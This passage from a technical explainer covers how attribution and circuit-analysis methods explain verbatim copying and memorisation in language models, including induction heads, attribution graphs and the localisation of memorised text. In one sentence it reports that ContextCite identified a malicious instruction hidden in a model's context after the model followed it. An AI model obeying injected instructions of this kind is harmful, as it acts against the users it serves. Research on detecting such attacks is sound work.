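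Contrastive attribution explains why a model chose one word over another, called the foil. It suits verbatim reproduction because a paraphrase would have used other words for the same content. If the model copied "money" from a quotation in the prompt, using "wealth" as the foil should trace the choice to that quotation and not to the general talk of rich people around it. In a near-verbatim copy, the foil comes from the original text. For example, if the model skipped "vast" and wrote "carelessness", the foil is "vast". Researchers have to report which foil they used, because a different one can give a different answer.

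Yin and Neubig tested the method on pairs of sentences in which one known word determines the correct grammar. Contrastive scores picked out that word better than ordinary scores, which did not always beat random scores. Yin and Neubig also asked ten graduate students to predict which of two words GPT-2 had favoured. The students were right 61.4% of the time without an explanation, 64.0% with gradient times input and 65.6% with its contrastive version. The gain for human readers is small, and neither test involved copied passages.

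### Baselines, sanity checks and impossibility theorems

Each of these scores depends on a comparison with a zero embedding, a deleted word or a foil. For the copied *Gatsby* sentence, an empty prompt is a poor comparison because it removes the request to repeat along with the quotation. Replacing the sentence with another quotation of the same length keeps the request and isolates the effect of Fitzgerald's words. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, ran integrated gradients with two common baselines and got results of different quality, with no way to know in advance which baseline would suit a given task.

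In 2018, Adebayo and colleagues introduced a sanity check for attribution methods on image models that replaces the trained weights with random ones. An explanation of what the model learned should then change completely, but some methods produced nearly the same image as before. A similar check for recalled text would compare the scores from a model trained on the passage with those from a checkpoint saved before the model was trained on it. If the same prompt words score highly in both, the pattern is not evidence of recall.

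Bilodeau and colleagues' theorems apply to methods that are complete and linear, including integrated gradients and SHAP, a popular method based on Shapley values. Linear here means that if a model simply adds up separate functions of its inputs, each input's score depends only on its own function. Suppose a user wants to infer from an input's score whether slightly increasing that input would raise or lower the output. For any model type as flexible as an ordinary neural network, the theorem gives

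specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

Sensitivity and specificity are the guaranteed rates of correct answers for models whose output rises and models whose output falls. A coin flip gets 50% on both, which reaches the limit.

The proof relies on completeness, which ties the scores to the model's output at a baseline that may be far from the input in question. Changing the model's behaviour away from the input can therefore give the score any chosen value, even if its behaviour near the input stays the same. As a result, two models that respond in opposite ways to a small change in the input can have the same score. The theorem concerns the worst case, but integrated gradients and SHAP also did little better than guessing in almost every test on small networks trained on five tabular and three image datasets.

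The theorems do not rule out input attribution. A user who knows more about the model may be able to draw sound conclusions, and the plain gradient is reliable for sufficiently small changes. Users can also run the model repeatedly on changed inputs, as Bilodeau and colleagues recommend. This can take many runs for continuous inputs. In one of their examples, checking whether small changes to ten pixels affect the output takes about 20,000 runs. With text, many useful questions need only one extra run, such as whether deleting "Daisy" lowers the probability of "money".

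### Fitting a simple model to many deletions

ContextCite uses repeated runs to score the sentences of a long context. It deletes a random selection of sentences and records the probability p that the model still gives to its original output. It repeats this with other random selections, converts each probability to log-odds, log(p/(1 − p)), and fits a linear model, the surrogate, to the results:

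predicted log-odds = b + w₁v₁ + w₂v₂ + … + w_d v_d

Here vᵢ is 1 if sentence i is present and 0 otherwise, b is a constant, and the weights wᵢ are the attribution scores. The fitting procedure, LASSO, penalises large weights and so sets most of them to zero. Since a statement usually depends on only a few sentences, a small number of runs can be enough. One example in the paper uses 32 runs for a context of 98 sentences, where leave-one-out would need 98 runs.

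Cohen-Wang and colleagues tested the scores by deleting the top-ranked sentences and measuring how much the probability of the output fell. They also checked whether the scores predicted the effect of new random deletions. On two question-answering datasets and one news summarization dataset, ContextCite with 32 runs matched or beat leave-one-out, attention, gradients and a measure of similarity in meaning. When they hid a malicious instruction in the context and the model followed it, ContextCite ranked that instruction first more than 95% of the time.

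ContextCite has to fit a new surrogate for every output. *Learning to Attribute with Attention* (2025) instead learns once, from many examples, to predict the effect of deletions from attention weights, so each new output needs little computation. This is a sounder use of attention because real deletions determine how much each weight should count. ARC-JSD, the method in *Attributing Response to Context* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2025), uses no surrogate. It deletes a sentence and uses the Jensen–Shannon divergence to measure how much the model's whole distribution over next tokens changes.

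### When the prompt contains the quotation twice

Suppose a user asks the model to quote the *Gatsby* sentence, which appears in the prompt once in an essay and again in a reader's comment. The figures below are invented for illustration.

| Left in the prompt | Probability of the exact sentence | Log-odds |
|---|---|---|
| Both copies | 98% | 3.9 |
| First copy only | 97% | 3.5 |
| Second copy only | 97% | 3.5 |
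| Neither copy | 5% | −2.9 |

Deleting either copy of the quotation lowers the log-odds by only 0.4, so leave-one-out gives almost no credit to either. Deleting both lowers the log-odds by 6.8. Leave-one-out misses this strong dependence on the quotation because one remaining copy has nearly the same effect as two.

A linear surrogate fitted to all four rows gives each copy a weight of 3.4, half of the total. This shows that the quotation matters, but it predicts that removing one copy would lower the log-odds by 3.4, when the real drop is 0.4. A sum of separate effects cannot represent that either copy alone is enough. Deleting all the copies together avoids this problem. A text search will find the exact copies, but paraphrases are harder to collect.

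The problem is common in real documents. In *One Fact, Many Places*, Yuan, Yao and colleagues (2026) studied questions about long reports that state the same fact in several places. They took questions that four models had answered correctly and masked the location that a benchmark listed as the source. The models still answered 76% to 94% of the questions correctly, depending on the model. When the researchers masked every place where they had found the fact, this fell to between 20% and 53%. Each model was tested on only 25 to 32 questions, which asked about facts rather than quotations, but the drop was large for all four.

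Deleting both copies shows that the output depends on the quotation, but Yuan and colleagues point out that no combination of masks can show which copy the model used. Changing "money" to "riches" in one copy would show which copy the model follows when the two differ, but the model might still have used the other copy, or both, when they were identical.

### When the passage is in the weights

If a model has memorised a sentence, its weights can act as another copy, which no change to the prompt can delete. Even with both quotations removed, the first words of the sentence may be enough for the model to reproduce the rest, as happens about a third of the time with Llama 1 30B. A small drop after deleting a quotation therefore shows that the model could reproduce the sentence without it, but not that the model did not use the quotation when it was there.

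Cohen-Wang and colleagues intended ContextCite to recognise such cases by giving the context no credit for text that came from training. In *Cited but Unused*, Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026) tested how well deletion scores make this distinction. They gave six models questions along with passages containing the answers, then replaced a fact, usually a date, with a false one throughout the passages and asked again. A model that repeated the original fact had relied on memory, while one that gave the false fact had used the passages. Memory accounted for 1.2% to 15.7% of the answers they could classify, depending on the model.

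The researchers then checked whether, without this substitution, attribution scores could identify which answers came from memory. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect separation, leave-one-out scored between 0.54 and 0.67. Comparing the model's predictions at the disputed token with and without the passages did better, averaging 0.79. But Abbas and colleagues conclude that even this comparison measures what the model knew rather than what it used.

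Their substitution test can also be applied to quotations. If "riches" replaces "money" in every copy of the *Gatsby* sentence in the prompt and the model writes "riches", it copied at least that word from the prompt. If it writes "money", the word probably came from the weights, especially if the model does not make the same change to comparable sentences it has never seen. This is stronger evidence than a deletion score, although it describes the model's behaviour on the altered prompt rather than the original.

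When the prompt contains only the opening of the sentence, input attribution can at best find the words that triggered the recall. Integrated gradients still has to divide the full change in the output among the prompt's tokens, so the heatmap for a recalled word can look as strong as the heatmap for a copied one. The trigger may not be a particular word. Huang and colleagues found that Pythia 6.9B could sometimes continue a memorised passage after they replaced words in the prompt with synonyms. Scores for prompt tokens also cannot identify the document from which the model learned the sentence, because that document is not in the prompt.

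## How does a model copy text that is in its prompt?

Scores for prompt tokens can show that a copied word depended on a quotation, but not how the network carried the word to the output. Component attribution identifies the attention heads and other parts that carried it. The best-known mechanism is the induction circuit. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues found it in small models with two attention layers and no MLPs (*A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, 2021).

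### The induction circuit

Suppose the prompt contains the *Gatsby* sentence, and the model has so far repeated it as far as "they smashed". The next word should be "up". If each word is one token, the circuit works as follows:

1. At every position, a previous-token head in an early layer attends to the token just before and adds a record of it to the residual stream. At "up" in the prompt, the residual stream then records both "up" and the fact that "smashed" came before it.
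2. In a later layer, an induction head at the newly written "smashed" compares the current token with these records. The match is at "up", so the head attends there.
3. The head copies the token it finds at that position, which raises the logit of "up".

The model adds "up" to its output, then repeats the same steps for the next word. No step depends on what the tokens mean (*What Survives the Reset*, 2026).

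Two matrices describe what an attention head does:

score(q, k) = x_qᵀ W_QK x_k

output(q) = Σ_k A(q, k) W_OV x_k

Here x_q and x_k are the residual streams at the current position and an earlier one, and A(q, k) is the attention weight, which a softmax computes from the scores. Elhage and colleagues call the two parts the query-key (QK) circuit, which determines where the head attends, and the output-value (OV) circuit, which determines what it copies from there. In an induction head, the QK circuit gives a high score when the current token matches the previous token recorded at an earlier position, and the OV circuit raises the logit of the token at that position. The record must exist before the induction head can use it, so these heads develop only in models with at least two attention layers.

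Matching a single token is not always enough to identify the next one. In the *Gatsby* sentence, "their" comes before both "money" and "vast", so if an induction head attended to the wrong place, the model might skip "money or their" and produce a near-verbatim copy. *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025) notes that this problem is pervasive in ordinary text, where words such as "the" and "New" have many possible successors. Elhage and colleagues found that some two-layer models also have a head that attends slightly further back than the previous token, presumably so that induction heads can match longer stretches such as "into their", which is followed only by "money".

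### Finding the heads that copy

To find induction heads in a larger model, researchers usually give it a block of random tokens twice. Nothing the model learned in training helps it predict the second block, but copying from the first predicts it perfectly. *Temporal Dependencies in In-Context Learning* (2026) defines a head's induction score as

I = 1/(N − 1) × Σ a(i, i − N + 1), for i from N + 1 to 2N − 1

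where N is the length of the block and a(i, j) is the attention from position i to position j. This is the head's average attention from each repeated token to the token that followed it the first time. A perfect induction head would score 1. With the 128-token blocks in *What Survives the Reset*, chance is about 0.008, and any head above 0.3 counts as an induction head.

The score shows where a head attends, but not whether copying depends on that head. Testing this requires ablation, which means removing or neutralising a component to see what changes. *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure* reports such a test on artificial token sequences. When the researchers set the output of every induction head to zero, performance fell to chance in models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters. In a model with 3 billion parameters, it dropped sharply but stayed above chance. Removing the same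 number of randomly chosen other heads had little effect.

Induction heads are therefore necessary for this kind of copying, but they do not account for all of it. *The Communication Map of a Transformer* (2026) measures how much a model's predictions improve when a random block is repeated. The five heads that the standard test identified produced only 60.8% of the improvement. Much of the rest came from related heads that had almost no effect when removed one at a time. *Reading Without a Reader* (2026) reports that removing the strongest induction head in Pythia 70M lowered a copying score by 1.41, while removing the MLP in the same layer lowered it by 2.16. A large drop after removing a component does not show that it specialises in copying, because the rest of the network may depend on its output.

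Copying is also spread across many heads because ordinary transformers have no part reserved for it. *Copy-Paste Language Models* (2026) describes models with a dedicated copying head. In a test at 1.7 billion parameters, these models had 4 induction heads besides the copying head, compared with 13 to 15 in ordinary models. The models with the copying head also copied random sequences better.

### Copying tokens and copying words

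A model can only copy random tokens one by one, but it could copy meaningful text in larger units. In *The Dual-Route Model of Induction*, Feucht, Todd and colleagues (2025) distinguish two kinds of attention head that copy text. Token induction heads copy the next token, as in the circuit above. Concept induction heads copy the meaning of a whole word or name, even if it consists of several tokens. The researchers compare these heads to two routes people use to read, one through letters and sounds and the other directly from a word to its meaning. To illustrate the second route, they cite a patient who read "canary" aloud as "parrot" after a brain injury.

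The study scored each attention head in Llama 2 7B, Llama 3 8B, OLMo 2 7B and Pythia 6.9B using patching, which replaces an internal activation with the one from another input. One prompt contains random tokens followed by a word such as "waxwing", which the tokenizer splits into "w", "ax" and "wing". The same random tokens then appear again, followed by "w", so the model should predict "ax". A corrupted version of the prompt has different random tokens in its first half, so there is no "waxwing" to copy.

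The researchers ran the model on the corrupted prompt but patched in one head's output from the original prompt, at the position just before "w". The next token there is "w", so a head that copies only the next token should not help with "ax". If the patch raises the probability of "ax" one step later, the head probably carried information about the whole word. The concept copying score is the average increase over 1,024 names and other subjects:

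concept score = mean of [P(c₂ with the patch) − P(c₂ without it)]

Here c₂ is the second token of the word. The token copying score uses the same procedure with random tokens in place of the word, and measures the increase for the first token instead:

token score = mean of [P(r₁ with the patch) − P(r₁ without it)]

The two rankings shared few top heads. Patching could also raise the probability of the second of two random tokens, but in every model the largest such effect was at most a third of the largest effect for real words. This suggests that concept heads carry meaningful units and not just lists of tokens. However, single heads had small effects. The top concept head in Llama 2 7B scored about ten times as high as the next one, yet it raised the probability of the second token by only 0.11 percentage points on average.

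Attention patterns gave further evidence. When Llama 2 7B is about to copy "windowpane", its token heads attend to "window", the next token, while its concept heads attend to "ane", the word's last token, where earlier research found that models tend to store a word's meaning. Across all heads in this model, the token copying score correlated with attention to the next token (r = 0.63), and the concept copying score with attention to the last token (r = 0.44). Both correlations are moderate, and some heads did both kinds of copying.

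### Removing each kind of head

Feucht and colleagues then gave the models lists of ten words to copy, translate into English, or replace with synonyms or antonyms. They ablated the highest-ranked heads of each kind by replacing their outputs with average outputs from ordinary text. The results for Llama 2 7B were as follows:

| Task | Token heads ablated | Concept heads ablated |
|---|---|---|
| Copy random tokens | Fails | Little change |
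| Copy English words | Little change | Little change |
| Translate, or give synonyms or antonyms | Little change | Accuracy falls |

Either kind of head is enough to copy English words, so the model can still copy them when only one kind is removed. A researcher who ablates only the token heads could therefore wrongly conclude that these heads play no part in copying ordinary words.

Llama 3 8B and OLMo 2 7B behaved similarly, although removing concept heads from OLMo also hurt its copying of random tokens. The separation was less clear in Pythia, where removing token heads also made the model worse at translation and at producing synonyms and antonyms. Feucht and colleagues have no good explanation for this, but they suggest that the two roles may be partly fused in Pythia, which was trained on 0.3 trillion tokens, compared with at least 2 trillion for the others. The separation was also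 weaker for single-token words.

In the experiment most relevant to verbatim reproduction, Feucht and colleagues gave each model a whole sentence from Vladimir Nabokov's novel *Pale Fire* twice, so that it would continue with a third copy. The intact Llama 2 7B repeated the sentence exactly. With its top 32 token heads ablated, it dropped "not without pleasure", changed "in many cases" to "many times", and moved "a kind of opalescent light" to the end. The researchers call this paraphrasing, but most of the words are still Nabokov's, so the output is closer to a loose copy.

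A Python example shows a larger change. The intact Llama 3 8B copied a four-line loop, while the ablated model rewrote it in one line. Of the four ablated models, only Llama 3 8B rewrote the code without changing what it did. The ablated OLMo left out the line that creates the list, and the ablated Llama 2 7B used an undefined variable. Pythia's version of the Nabokov sentence changed the meaning, saying that the narrator agreed with the comments. With only 16 heads ablated and more of the opening provided, Pythia produced an almost exact copy.

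These examples support the idea that models can copy meaning without copying exact words, but Feucht and colleagues did not measure how often the ablated models paraphrase or how close the outputs are to the originals. They chose 32 heads because that number showed the effect without stopping the copying altogether. The word-list experiment, with 1,024 prompts per task, is stronger evidence for two routes.

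A further patching experiment tested what concept heads carry. The researchers took the outputs of Llama 2 7B's top 80 concept heads as it translated a Spanish word into Italian, and patched them into a prompt asking for a translation from Japanese into Chinese. The model then tended to give the Spanish word's meaning in Chinese. The heads apparently carried the meaning but not the language, which came from other parts of the network. A model that reworded the *Gatsby* sentence in the prompt could use concept heads in the same way, taking the idea of "money" from the sentence and expressing it as "wealth".

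Later studies have applied the distinction between concept and token heads to other problems. *Vector Arithmetic in Concept and Token Subspaces* (Feucht, Wallace and Bau, 2025) uses the weights of these heads to separate information about meaning from information about spelling and word form in Llama 2 7B. Calculations such as Athens − Greece + China = Beijing were correct 80% of the time on activations transformed with the concept heads' weights, compared with 47% on the raw activations. The token heads' weights brought out relationships such as coding − code + dance = dancing. *A Mechanistic Understanding of Pronoun Fidelity in LLMs* (2026) reports that a small set of concept heads matters for choosing the pronoun that belongs to a person mentioned earlier, while token-level copying tends to repeat the most recent pronoun.

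### Fuzzy induction

Researchers found both kinds of head by testing models on artificial prompts. *HeadVis* (Luger, Kamath and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool for studying what a head does on ordinary text. The tool plots a model's heads by layer, induction score or other measures, and a researcher can select one to see which tokens it attends to in real documents. It can also break the head's QK and OV circuits down into features, patterns of activity that often correspond to recognisable concepts.

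In Claude 3.5 Haiku, an Anthropic model, induction heads in early layers mostly matched exact tokens. Heads in middle layers often performed what the researchers call fuzzy induction, matching translations, opposites, family relations such as "aunt" and "uncle", or items in the same position in different lists. One head matched rhyming words. At the word "gleam" in a poem, it attended to the line break after "dream" on an earlier line, although "gleam" had not appeared before.

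The feature breakdown traced this to the head's QK circuit, where a feature for an "ea" sound at the end of a line matched a feature for a line break after an "ee" sound. Although this match was only approximate, the OV circuit then copied the line break exactly and promoted it as the next token, as in an ordinary induction head. A head like this might help a model return to a quotation after it has changed a word. For example, if the model has written "riches" where Fitzgerald wrote "money", a match on meaning could still lead it to the next word, "or". Luger and colleagues did not test this on quotations.

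They warn that a head's behaviour on general text "rarely matches what a narrow task suggests", and several of their case studies support this:

- Earlier research had identified a head that helps measure the length of a line. It also attends between the parts of split words and between the parts of years, such as "1" and "776".
- None of the text that most strongly activated a head known for selecting multiple-choice answers was a multiple-choice question. The head seems to have a more general role in repeating relevant content from the context.
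- Another head attended from a country's name to the one foreign city in a list of five in 98% of 185 test sentences. In ordinary text, many of its strongest responses did not clearly fit that rule.

This warning also applies to the random-token test for induction heads. The test misses fuzzy matches because it only counts attention to tokens that follow an identical token. A head that passes the test may do other things in ordinary text, so ablating it could change a model's output for reasons unrelated to copying.

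### Attribution graphs

A copied word may pass through many MLP neurons as well as attention heads. A single neuron often responds to several unrelated things, which makes its role hard to describe. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) replaces the neurons with features that are easier to interpret and draws the connections between those features as an attribution graph.

The features come from a cross-layer transcoder, a separate network that learns to reproduce the outputs of the model's MLPs. It computes the features at layer ℓ from the residual stream x_ℓ, and approximates each MLP's output from the features at that layer and all earlier ones:

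a_ℓ = JumpReLU(W_enc,ℓ x_ℓ)

ŷ_ℓ = Σ_{k ≤ ℓ} W_dec,k→ℓ a_k

JumpReLU sets values below a threshold to zero. Training minimises the difference between ŷ_ℓ and the real MLP output y_ℓ, with a penalty for having too many active features. The largest transcoder for an 18-layer research model had 10 million features, and about 88 were active at each token on average.

Replacing the MLPs with the transcoder gives a replacement model, which does not behave exactly like the original. Ameisen and colleagues therefore also build a local replacement model for each prompt. They add the transcoder's errors back in as separate terms and freeze the attention weights and rescaling factors at their values in the original model. The local replacement model then gives exactly the same output as the original on that prompt, and the direct effect of one feature on another is linear.

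An attribution graph shows the local replacement model's calculation for one output token. Its nodes are the prompt tokens, the active features, the errors and the possible output tokens. The edge from a source s to a target t has the weight

edge(s → t) = a_s × w_{s→t}

where a_s is the source feature's activation and w_{s→t} is the strength of the connection. If a feature has an activation of 4 and a connection strength of 0.5, for example, it adds 2 to its target. The incoming edges of a feature add up to its value before the threshold.

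In one example, the 18-layer model completes "The National Digital Analytics Group (N" with "DAG". The graph shows separate paths from "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group" to features that promote their initials, and from those features to "DAG". When the researchers suppressed the features for one of these words, the features for its initial also weakened, as expected from the graph.

A full graph can have millions of edges, so the method prunes it. It measures each node's influence on the output along every path, then keeps the nodes that account for about 80% of the total. This typically cuts the number of nodes by a factor of ten, while the share of behaviour explained falls by only 20%. A completeness score measures how much of the input to the important nodes comes from features and tokens instead of errors. In a graph for another acronym, the default pruning setting left 55 nodes and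 a score of 0.70, and a stricter one left 27 nodes and a score of 0.58.

### How closely the graphs match the model

The replacement model built from the largest transcoder for the 18-layer model predicted the same next token as the original in about half of the test cases. To exclude easy predictions, Ameisen and colleagues tested only tokens that the original predicted correctly with a probability below 80%. Tokens in a verbatim copy often have much higher probabilities, so this figure does not show how well the replacement model copies.

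The local replacement model matches every output of the original model by design, but it may use a different mechanism. In tests, a feature's influence on another feature in the graph correlated well with the effect of removing it from the original model (a rank correlation of 0.72). Changing features in either model also had similar effects one layer later, but the differences grew quickly over further layers. Ameisen and colleagues therefore treat the graphs as hypotheses to test.

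The result also depends on the units used to build the graph. On one prompt, 61% of the influence of the prompt tokens on the output avoided error nodes in a graph built with a cross-layer transcoder, compared with 37% when each layer had its own transcoder. *Cross-Layer TopK* (2026) reports that choosing active features jointly across layers raised this share by an average of 4 percentage points over 100 prompts. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) finds that many transcoder features closely resemble single neurons, and builds useful graphs directly from neurons. Anthropic has released software for applying the method to open models (*Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools*, 2025).

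### Why the original graphs miss much of copying

Ameisen and colleagues show the method's main weakness with the prompt "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", which Claude 3.5 Haiku continues with "Sally". The attribution graph connects "Sally" in the prompt to features that promote "Sally", and those features to the output. This correctly identifies the source of the word, but it does not explain why the model copied the word after "Aunt" instead of some other word.

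The omission results from freezing the attention weights. The graph can then trace what each head moved through its OV circuit, but not how the QK circuit made the head attend where it did. For the copied *Gatsby* sentence, such a graph might link each output word to the same word in the prompt, but it would leave out the previous-token records and the matching step that make the copying sequential. The tests described above have the same gap because they also hold the attention weights fixed while changing features.

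Ameisen and colleagues say that this limitation makes the graphs "essentially useless" in many cases. In a multiple-choice question about the end of the Second World War, for instance, the graph traces the answer "B" to the letter B in the prompt but does not show how the model selected 1945. Copying a longer passage verbatim depends on attention at every step, so a graph without QK circuits explains it poorly.

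### Query-key attribution

Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, extended the method to explain attention. A head's score depends on the residual streams at two positions, and each residual stream is approximately a sum of features. The score therefore splits into contributions from pairs of features:

score(q, k) ≈ Σ_i Σ_j a_i b_j (u_iᵀ W_QK v_j)

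Here a_i and b_j are the activations of features at the current and earlier positions, and u_i and v_j are those features' directions in the residual stream. Bias and error terms make up the rest of the score. Sorting the feature pairs by the size of their contribution to the score shows which pairs led the head to attend to the earlier position.

The researchers also have to know which heads carried the copied information. For each edge between positions, they calculate a head loading, which is the part of the edge that passed through a particular head:

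loading(h) = a_s a_t (v_tᵀ W_OV,h v_s) × A_h(t, s)

A_h(t, s) is head h's attention weight from the target position to the source. With transcoders, the number of possible routes through several heads grows exponentially with the number of layers between two features. Kamath and colleagues avoid this by finding features in the residual stream at every layer and tracing only from one layer to the next. But effects through the MLPs are then no longer linear, so those parts of the graph may be harder to interpret or specific to a single prompt.

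On the "Aunt Sally" prompt, the extended method recovers both steps of induction. At the first "Sally", some heads attend to "Aunt" and record that it was the preceding token. Their attention scores come mostly from a match between features for first names and features for titles that precede names, such as "Aunt" or "Mr.". At the second "Aunt", other heads attend back to "Sally". Part of their score favours any name, and another part specifically favours the name of an aunt or uncle.

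This copying looks less mechanical than the textbook circuit because the heads use the kind of word as well as its identity. When the prompt names "Aunt Mary Sue" and ends with "Aunt Mary", the method finds an exact match between "Mary" and a feature for the token after "Mary". A separate, fuzzier match between features for aunts' and uncles' names adds to the score, so both kinds of matching can contribute to the same copied word.

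Kamath and colleagues tested their explanation of why Haiku copies "Sally" by suppressing the feature for an aunt's or uncle's name only where the relevant heads' QK circuits read it. When they suppressed it enough, Haiku stopped copying "Sally" and predicted common names for aunts instead. This is good evidence that the feature helped direct attention on this prompt, but they had to intervene on roughly 3% to 10% of the model's heads. They suspect that later heads compensate when earlier ones stop attending. When they froze the attention of the other heads, they needed less than half as many interventions.

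The method explains the scores, but attention weights also depend on competition between positions. A head may attend to "Sally" partly because something lowered the score of another name, and researchers still have to look for such effects by hand. Kamath and colleagues also left the effect of word order for future work. This omission matters when a prompt contains two identical quotations, because their words match equally well and their positions may determine which one the model copies.

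Other researchers are trying to make attention easier to trace. Franco, Tassis and colleagues (2026) developed ACC++, which uses a single run of the model to identify the signals that cause a head to attend to a particular token, without a replacement model or patching. The OpenMOSS team at Fudan University replaces both attention layers and MLPs with more interpretable units, and Neuronpedia's *Circuit Tracing with Interpretable Attention* provides the resulting graphs for the small model Qwen3 1.7B. Each of these attention units can write in only one direction in the residual stream. Luger and colleagues point out that such designs split token copying across many units, because a head that can copy any token needs to write in many directions.

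*Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (2025) trains GPT-2 further so that its heads attend to fewer tokens. On average, the sparse model needed 3.4 times fewer heads than the original to account for 90% of the attribution along an edge. In one example, five heads carried the information that more than forty had carried before. The resulting graphs are simpler, but they explain the retrained model, which may not copy a passage in the same way as the original.

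## Which parts of the model recall a passage from its weights?

If the prompt stops at "retreated", the model can't copy the rest of the *Gatsby* sentence from the prompt, so the rest has to come from the weights. There are two broad accounts of how the weights store it. In a localised account, a small set of heads, neurons or weights stores the passage, and removing that set would erase the passage but little else. In a distributed account, many parts of the network each contribute a little, and most of them also have other functions.

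To compare these accounts, researchers usually look for parts of the network that behave differently on memorised text. They then change those parts and check whether the model still reproduces the text.

### Gradients and rare words

In *Localizing Paragraph Memorization in Language Models*, Stoehr, Gordon and colleagues (2024) studied GPT-Neo 125M, a small open model with 12 layers and 12 attention heads per layer. They gave it the first 50 tokens of each of 13,450 passages from the Pile. The 442 passages it completed exactly formed the memorised group. The comparison group was 12,422 passages for which the output matched at most the first 10 tokens of the ending.

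For 50 passages from each group, they measured how much a small change in each weight would affect the loss (the model's prediction error on the ending). These gradients were larger overall for the comparison group, as is usual for text that a model predicts poorly. But memorised passages had relatively large gradients in the lower layers, while the comparison passages had relatively large ones in the higher layers.

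A large gradient shows that changing a weight would change the prediction, but the weight need not store the passage. Stoehr and colleagues therefore tried to remove memorised passages by minimising

−L(memorised passage) + D_KL(other passages)

L is the loss on the memorised ending, and D_KL measures how far the predictions on other passages have moved from the original model's. Changing only the 0.1% of weights with the largest gradients removed more memorised text than changing all the weights, and disturbed other text less. Changing a random 0.1% did not work. Even with the best choice of weights, removing memorised passages without affecting others was hard.

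Under this objective, the largest gradients were in one attention head, head 2 in layer 1. At the first generated token, this head attends mostly to rare words in the prompt, such as "Subscribe", "Washington" and "email" in a newsletter notice. Its attention correlated with token frequency at −0.97. Replacing "email" with a random token shortened the exact match by 45 tokens, although the word was about 20 tokens before the ending. Stoehr and colleagues suggest that the model may use a passage's rare words as a signature to look up the rest.

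This is weak evidence that the head stores passages. The correlation covers all the passages in the study, memorised or not, so the head may attend to rare words in any text. Patching experiments in the same study also pointed to other components. Much of the memorised text was probably boilerplate with many copies in the Pile, since the printed examples are newsletter sign-ups, a baseball trademark notice and web page code.

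### Testing methods against a known answer

Nobody knows in advance which neurons store a passage, so it is hard to tell whether a localisation method has found the right ones. Chang, Thomason and Jia (2023), in *Do Localization Methods Actually Localize Memorized Data in LLMs?*, created cases where the right neurons are known. Their injection benchmark uses 156 sentences about things that became well known in 2021, such as the Gamma variant of the coronavirus, and models trained on older data. For each sentence, they picked 1% of a model's MLP neurons at random and trained only the outgoing weights of those neurons until the model had memorised the sentence.

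Each localisation method then had to identify these neurons. The table shows the share each method found in Pythia 2.8B when it could select 1%, 2% or 5% of the neurons in each layer.

| Method | How it scores a neuron | 1% named | 2% named | 5% named |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard Concrete | Learns which neurons to leave on so that the model can still recite | 34.3% | 50.1% | 72.1% |
| Slimming | Does the same, but can leave neurons partly on | 37.0% | 50.7% | 61.5% |
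| Integrated gradients | Adds up gradients as the activation rises from zero | 11.6% | 16.9% | 23.9% |
| Zero-out | Switches off one neuron at a time | 10.6% | 15.0% | 21.4% |
| Activations | Measures the size of the neuron's contribution | 7.8% | 12.8% | 30.5% |
| Random choice | None | 1.0% | 2.0% | 5.0% |

Hard Concrete and Slimming did best, probably because they evaluate neurons in combination. Switching off one neuron at a time can miss neurons that substitute for each other, just as leave-one-out can miss a quotation that appears twice in the prompt. Every method beat chance, but when each could select only as many neurons as the researchers had trained, the best method found 37% of the trained neurons.

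Chang and colleagues built a deletion benchmark from text that models had already memorised, because ordinary training does not confine a sentence to a random 1% of neurons. The benchmark has 505 sequences for each of two Pythia models and 105 for GPT-2 XL. They switched off the neurons that a method selected for one sequence, then measured how well the model could still predict that sequence and the other memorised ones. They did not retrain the model, because retraining can suppress a passage even if it changes the wrong weights.

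Switching off the 0.5% of neurons selected by Hard Concrete made Pythia 6.9B forget 57.7% of the target tokens on average. However, with every method, it was difficult to erase the target without also harming the model's recall of other sequences. The neurons evidently contribute to recall, but they are not specific to one passage. Both benchmarks cover only MLP neurons, so they don't measure how much attention heads contribute.

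### How much of the recalled text depends on the prompt?

Huang and colleagues studied recall with pairs of Pythia models. Both models in a pair continued training from the same checkpoint on almost the same data, but only one had a set of new passages in its data, inserted at a controlled frequency. The other model shows what would have happened without those passages.

In the model that had memorised the passages, the researchers replaced the residual stream at one prompt token and one layer with that from unrelated text and checked whether the next recalled token changed. They repeated this for every prompt token and layer. Some recalled tokens did not depend on the prompt at any location, and these became more common as the recitation went on. They often followed from the sentence's structure instead. For example, a closing bracket depended on the opening bracket, and an object on its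 verb. In the *Gatsby* sentence, the model might need the stored passage for "carelessness" but not for "or".

Huang and colleagues infer that a model may memorise only some of the tokens in a passage and fill in the rest by ordinary language modelling. The declining dependence on the prompt is weak support for this, because the model's own output contains more of the passage as the recitation continues and can cue the next word. The prompt would therefore matter less even if the weights held every word. The model that had never seen the passages correctly predicted about 25% of the recalled tokens, which is better support for the inference.

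The researchers excluded those tokens from a further experiment, in which they patched internal states from the model that had memorised the passages into the one that had not. Patching the residual stream after the last layer gave the correct next token 85% of the time, so the states of the two models are largely interchangeable. But patching a single location could produce only the next one or two recalled tokens, and almost never four, so none of the states they tested held the whole passage.

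They also measured how far each layer's work depended on having seen the passage:

R = (p_in − p_none) / (p_out − p_none)

Here p_out is the success rate when the patch includes the output of an MLP or attention layer. For p_in, the patch includes only the layer's input, and the model that never saw the passage computes the output with its own weights. For p_none, the patch includes neither. If these rates were 50%, 30% and 10%, R would be 50%.

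R was above 50% in most layers, so weights that had learned nothing from the passage could produce much of the same effect. It was about 30% in MLP layers 1 and 3 and attention layers 1 and 4, so these layers probably hold some information specific to the passages. They are low layers, which fits the gradient pattern that Stoehr and colleagues found. The experiment used a 160-million-parameter model and measured only the next token, so it does not show how a large model recalls a whole page.

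Huang and colleagues also inserted passages with their tokens in random order. After the same number of exposures, models usually reproduced longer stretches of the original passages than of the shuffled ones. Later checkpoints, which were better language models, also reproduced more than earlier ones. Both results suggest that recall uses the model's general language ability, because a simple store of token strings should hold shuffled text equally well.

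### Where recitation starts

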